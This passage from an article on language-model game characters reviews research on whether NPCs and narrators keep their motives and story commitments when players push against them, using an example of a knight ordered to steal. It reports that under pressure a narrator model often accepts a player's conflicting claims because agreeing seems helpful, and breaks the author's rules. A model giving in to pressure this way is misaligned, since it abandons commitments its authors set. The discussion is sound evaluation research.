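Figueiredo and Elumeze then redesigned the detailed version so that it retrieved only the background and character traits relevant to each line. They had GPT-4o, rather than players, score the replies to 60 scripted lines on a scale from 1 to 4. The Interviewer became more consistent, but the suspects' average scores fell from 3.20 to 2.75 for variety and from 3.50 to 2.85 for relevance. They conclude that a character who anchors the game benefits from tight constraints, while a suspect needs room to improvise. GPT-4o also wrote the replies, so its scores are weaker evidence than a player study.

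The knight should be as firm as the Interviewer about stealing, but could be as free as Mark in how she talks about it.

In an earlier trial of *The Interview*, players weren't sure whether the characters were listening, so Figueiredo and Elumeze added an indicator and a live transcript of the player's speech. Replies could also take about three seconds with the detailed prompt, and Mian and colleagues report delays of up to 15 seconds in other systems. A player who orders a theft and hears nothing for 15 seconds may not know whether the knight is reluctant or the server is slow.

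### Scoring behaviour against motivation

Zong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EvolvingWorld*, tested directly whether characters act on their motives. Their software takes a moment in a classic novel and lets language models continue the story from there. Each character has three pieces of text:

- a profile, whose headings the model chooses to suit the book, such as a detective's habits or an orphan's place in society;
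- a hidden tracker, which records small signs that the character may be changing;
- a motivation for the current scene.

Before each scene, the software picks the characters, place and situation, then writes a motivation for each participant. The characters take turns thinking, speaking and acting, and can't see one another's thoughts. After the scene, the software updates their profiles and trackers.

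The tracker is meant to prevent sudden changes of personality. If the knight hesitates briefly over the purse, the tracker records this, but her profile still describes her as honest. If she hesitates in several later scenes, the software may eventually revise the profile. This might have kept Isabella from becoming a lover of literature after a few conversations.

It wouldn't necessarily protect the knight from a persistent player. The model determines when the evidence is strong enough to change her profile, and a player who complains every evening that her honesty leaves the party hungry will provide plenty. People do change under this sort of pressure, so the result might be a good story, but it would be hard to tell whether she had grown or the player had worn her down.

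Zong and colleagues score "Motivation-Driven Behavior" with another language model as judge. The judge starts at 50, adds from 1 to 10 points for each merit and subtracts from 1 to 10 for each flaw:

score = min(100, max(0, 50 + merits − flaws))

The judge checks whether it can trace each major decision to a motivation, whether thoughts, actions and speech are consistent, and whether motivations last through the scene unless something important happens. Its instructions describe characters who are helpful or cooperative without a motivational basis as showing "generic AI behavior". Isabella would have lost points for agreeing to the Shakespeare reading. A related test of fidelity to the profile penalizes characters who gradually become more helpful or emotionally balanced than the profile warrants.

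A character can be passive if that suits her. But if she has a motivation that should influence the scene and she only reacts to others, the judge treats that as a flaw.

These are some of the average scores, including two models that Zong and colleagues trained on material from the books:

| Model | Motivation-driven behaviour |
|---|---|
| Claude-4.6-Opus | 99.0 |
| Claude-4.6-Sonnet | 98.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 95.0 |
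| GPT-5.3-Chat | 93.7 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, after training | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, before training | 20.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 30.7 |

By this measure, the strongest models almost never have a character act without a motive. But the main judge was Claude-4.6-Sonnet, which ranked second and scored its own output as well as that of its most closely related model. The low scores also reflect unusable output as well as weak motives. If a model's output became unusable after N completed scenes, Zong and colleagues multiplied the affected scores by N / (N + 1). A character with an average of 80 over four scenes would fall to 64 if the model got the format wrong in the fifth.

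The scale can also score a character who gives in to the player above one who refuses. Suppose the knight earns 8, 7 and 6 points for worrying about the pilgrims, questioning the player and offering to sell her saddle, but then takes the purse anyway. If the judge counts the theft as one flaw, it can subtract at most 10 points, so she scores at least 50 + 21 − 10 = 61. A knight who simply refuses and earns one merit of 8 scores 58.

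A character can also act faithfully on a badly chosen motivation. When Zong and colleagues removed the character state from the version using GPT-5.3-Chat, the quality of its scene motivations fell from 83.9 to 57.1, but motivation-driven behaviour fell only from 93.7 to 86.5. If the software decided before the scene at the shrine that the knight most wanted to please her friends, robbing the pilgrims could count as motivated. The separate score for motivation quality is meant to catch this by measuring whether the new motivation fits her profile.

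In *EvolvingWorld*, the characters interact only with one another, so a score of 99 shows that a character acts on her motives when no player is trying to talk her out of them.

### A player who tries to break the story

Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, tested how a narrator, rather than a character, handles a difficult player. They turned 100 film synopses into interactive stories. In each, the model under test acts as the Dungeon Master, and another model, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, acts as the player. The player might accuse someone before there is any evidence, or try to skip to a later part of the plot. It knows only what its character could know and takes one action per turn.

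Each story has a list of established facts and a set of commitments, which are rules the author doesn't want broken. An invariant must stay true for part of the story, such as the hero remaining undercover. An ordering rule requires one event to come before another. An achievement is something that must happen before the story can succeed. After each reply, a model acting as auditor looks for three kinds of conflict:

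- The narrator contradicts an established fact, for example by letting someone stroll through a locked door.
- The narrator breaks a commitment, for example by revealing the villain too early.
- The narrator ignores what the player tried to do.

The narrator may block the player's action, but has to acknowledge the attempt and explain what happens. The knight has to do much the same for a refusal to be convincing.

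A confirmed conflict ends the story. Otherwise it continues until the narrator has met every achievement or the story reaches 100 turns:

| Model | Average turns | Fact conflicts | Commitment conflicts | Player ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 64% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 16.8 | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 55% | 32% | 23% |
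| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 65% | 47% | 12% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 66% | 54% | 11% |

A single reply can contain more than one kind of conflict, so some rows add up to more than 100%. After 20 turns, 42% of GPT-5.2's stories had survived, so an average of about 4% of the remaining stories failed at each turn. These figures may not apply to the stronger models that have appeared since.

Ma and colleagues also tried GPT-4o-mini with a cooperative player, using a different auditor for both versions of the comparison. The average story lasted 46.1 turns instead of 22.2. Because the cooperative stories were longer, the fairest comparison is the number of conflicts per 100 turns played:

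| | Difficult player | Cooperative player |
|---|---|---|
| Stories ending with a fact conflict | 60 of 100 | 56 of 100 |
| Fact conflicts per 100 turns | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Stories ending with a commitment conflict | 26 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| Commitment conflicts per 100 turns | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Pressure roughly doubled the rate of factual mistakes but made broken commitments about six times as frequent. Commitments are the closest thing to a character's motives in these stories, since both are supposed to hold whatever the player wants. The comparison covers only one small model, so other models may respond differently.

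Ma and colleagues offer three reasons for the failures. The model has no separate record of the world and must reconstruct it from the conversation each time. Its training doesn't explicitly penalize a contradiction that reads well. When a player makes a conflicting claim, the model often accepts it because agreeing seems helpful. If the third reason is correct, the narrator's problem is much like Isabella's, but the experiment didn't separate its effect from those of the other two.

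HiAgent, a memory system that summarises earlier events for the model, reduced commitment conflicts from 26% to 4% with GPT-4o-mini, but the narrator ignored the player in 38% of stories, up from 13%. Ma and colleagues think the summaries may have lost the details of what the player had just tried to do. A knight with this kind of memory might keep her vow but fail to respond to the player's latest action.

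The benchmark doesn't show whether any characters refused for their own reasons. The narrator could have the knight rob the shrine without failing, unless the author had made a commitment against it. An author could add an invariant that she takes nothing from an altar, but the auditor would detect a violation only after the narrator had written the theft.

### Refusing on the author's behalf

*DIARYPLAY* (Xu, Cha and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns a short account of someone's day into a small game that a friend can play. The writer and the software together produce a profile of each character, including personality, mood, relationships and way of speaking, and put the important events in order. GPT-4o then runs the NPCs.

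In one example, a player called Bob plays Kelly, who is about to have dinner with her friends Julie and Jack. Bob goes to clean a bookshelf instead. The software has prepared two next activities for each NPC, one in case the player follows the story and another in case he doesn't, so Jack organises the wardrobe and Julie practises her music. Bob then tells Jack that he wants to skip dinner. Jack replies that dinner is important and suggests that they eat together.

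Jack talks as if he cares about meals, but the software makes him disagree with Bob because dinner is the next event in the story. This is a more polite version of the excuse that Riedl and Stern's merchant Saleh gave when the plot stopped him from attacking Hassan. But the language model can invent an excuse for any situation, so the designers don't have to write it. Bob can stay away from dinner as long as he likes, but the story won't continue until he goes.

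Xu and colleagues recognise that a character's personality can conflict with the storyline. In their example, a character loves travelling but is supposed to be working hard for an exam, so a road trip would suit his personality but make little sense in the story. Their software therefore uses both personality and storyline to plan what the NPCs do.

To test this, they asked 16 people to rank NPC activities by believability, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The evaluators made 192 sets of rankings:

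| How the activities were chosen | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Profile and storyline | 2.37 |
| By the story's human author | 2.58 |
| Profile only | 2.74 |
| Storyline only | 3.31 |
| Around an object picked at random | 4.00 |

Adding the profile to the storyline made the activities significantly more believable. Adding the storyline to the profile also raised average believability, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). So the evidence for giving characters a personality is stronger than the evidence for also making them protect the plot. The evaluators saw only written tables of activities, such as cooking or watching television, and didn't judge replies like Jack's.

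### Three reasons for the same "no"

DiaryPlay also withholds any reply that breaks OpenAI's usage policies, so Jack might not answer a player for a reason unrelated to his character or the dinner. Language models are also trained to refuse some requests, whatever character they are playing.

Suppose the player orders the knight to take the purse, and she doesn't. There are at least three possible reasons:

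- She refuses from motive. "That money belongs to the pilgrims. I'll pay for supper myself."
- The model has lost track of the story. "What purse? The altar is empty."
- The model declines the content. "I can't help with stealing."

The third answer is easy to recognise when the model breaks character. It is much harder to recognise when the same objection appears in the knight's voice, because the knight's honesty and the model's caution would both lead to an objection to theft. Her refusal might then look like proof of a stable motive even though her profile had no effect on it.

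A designer can find out by changing one thing at a time and giving the order again:

| Change | Refusal from motive | Lost track of the story | Content refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make her a cheerful thief | Should disappear | Should remain | Should remain |
| Remind the model that the purse is on the altar | Should remain | Should disappear | Should remain |

Keeping motives matters as much for a thief as for a knight. If a character's profile describes a lifelong pickpocket but he refuses to steal a purse, the model's caution has replaced his motives, and he is out of character even though he has behaved well.

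Another method is to give the character a motive that the model is unlikely to act on by default. Suppose the knight has sworn not to eat before sunset on a fast day, and the player offers her an apple at noon. No content rule forbids apples, so if she refuses and the same character without the vow accepts, the vow is the likely reason. A refusal like Jack's, which protects the plot, needs one more comparison, in which the designer removes dinner from the storyline and checks whether Jack still treats it as important.

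### Measuring how long a refusal lasts

None of these experiments gave a character an order that conflicted with her profile and counted how many times the player had to repeat it before she gave in. A fairly simple test would be to give the knight the same order ten times in different ways, such as asking again, pleading hunger, claiming that the priest had agreed, or insisting that she had already promised. The researcher could then plot the share of refusals that still held after each turn, which would give a curve like the one Ma and colleagues drew for stories.

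The researcher would have to treat some of these attempts differently. If the priest really has agreed, the knight should change her mind, because taking the purse would no longer be theft. If the player only claims that he agreed, she could go and ask him. A knight who never gave in would get a perfect score for firmness but be as crude as a flat ban on theft. Isabella likewise needed to accept some suggestions for her party, but not all.

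It would also help to reread the knight's profile after the tenth attempt. She might still be refusing while her hidden tracker filled with doubts, or she might have given in once but stayed honest in every later scene. Players would probably find a knight with that single lapse more believable than one who slowly forgot why she had objected, but researchers would need to ask players to confirm this.

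Results from different systems are hard to compare. Mian and colleagues found no shared benchmark for the believability of these characters, and say that researchers use incompatible methods and often don't publish their prompts. Studies rarely measure consistency over long periods. Mian and colleagues judged that only 12 of the 42 papers gave enough technical detail for readers to understand or reproduce the system.

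A game can make the decision without the language model. In *Killer on Board*, one of the games in the review, a behaviour tree, a set of hand-written conditions and actions, controls changes in a character's state, while a small language model provides the dialogue. A designer could use the same division for the knight. The tree would decide that she won't take the purse, and the model would write her lines. The player's arguments couldn't change that decision, though the model might still write a line in which she promises him the money.

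Another system in the review, BPST, avoids that risk by having the model write the dialogue before the game goes on sale, with several versions of each line in different emotional tones. During play, the software chooses among these versions. A studio could read every refusal in advance and remove any in which the knight gave way. She could be patient the first time the player asked and furious the fifth, but she would have no answer to an argument that nobody at the studio had thought of.
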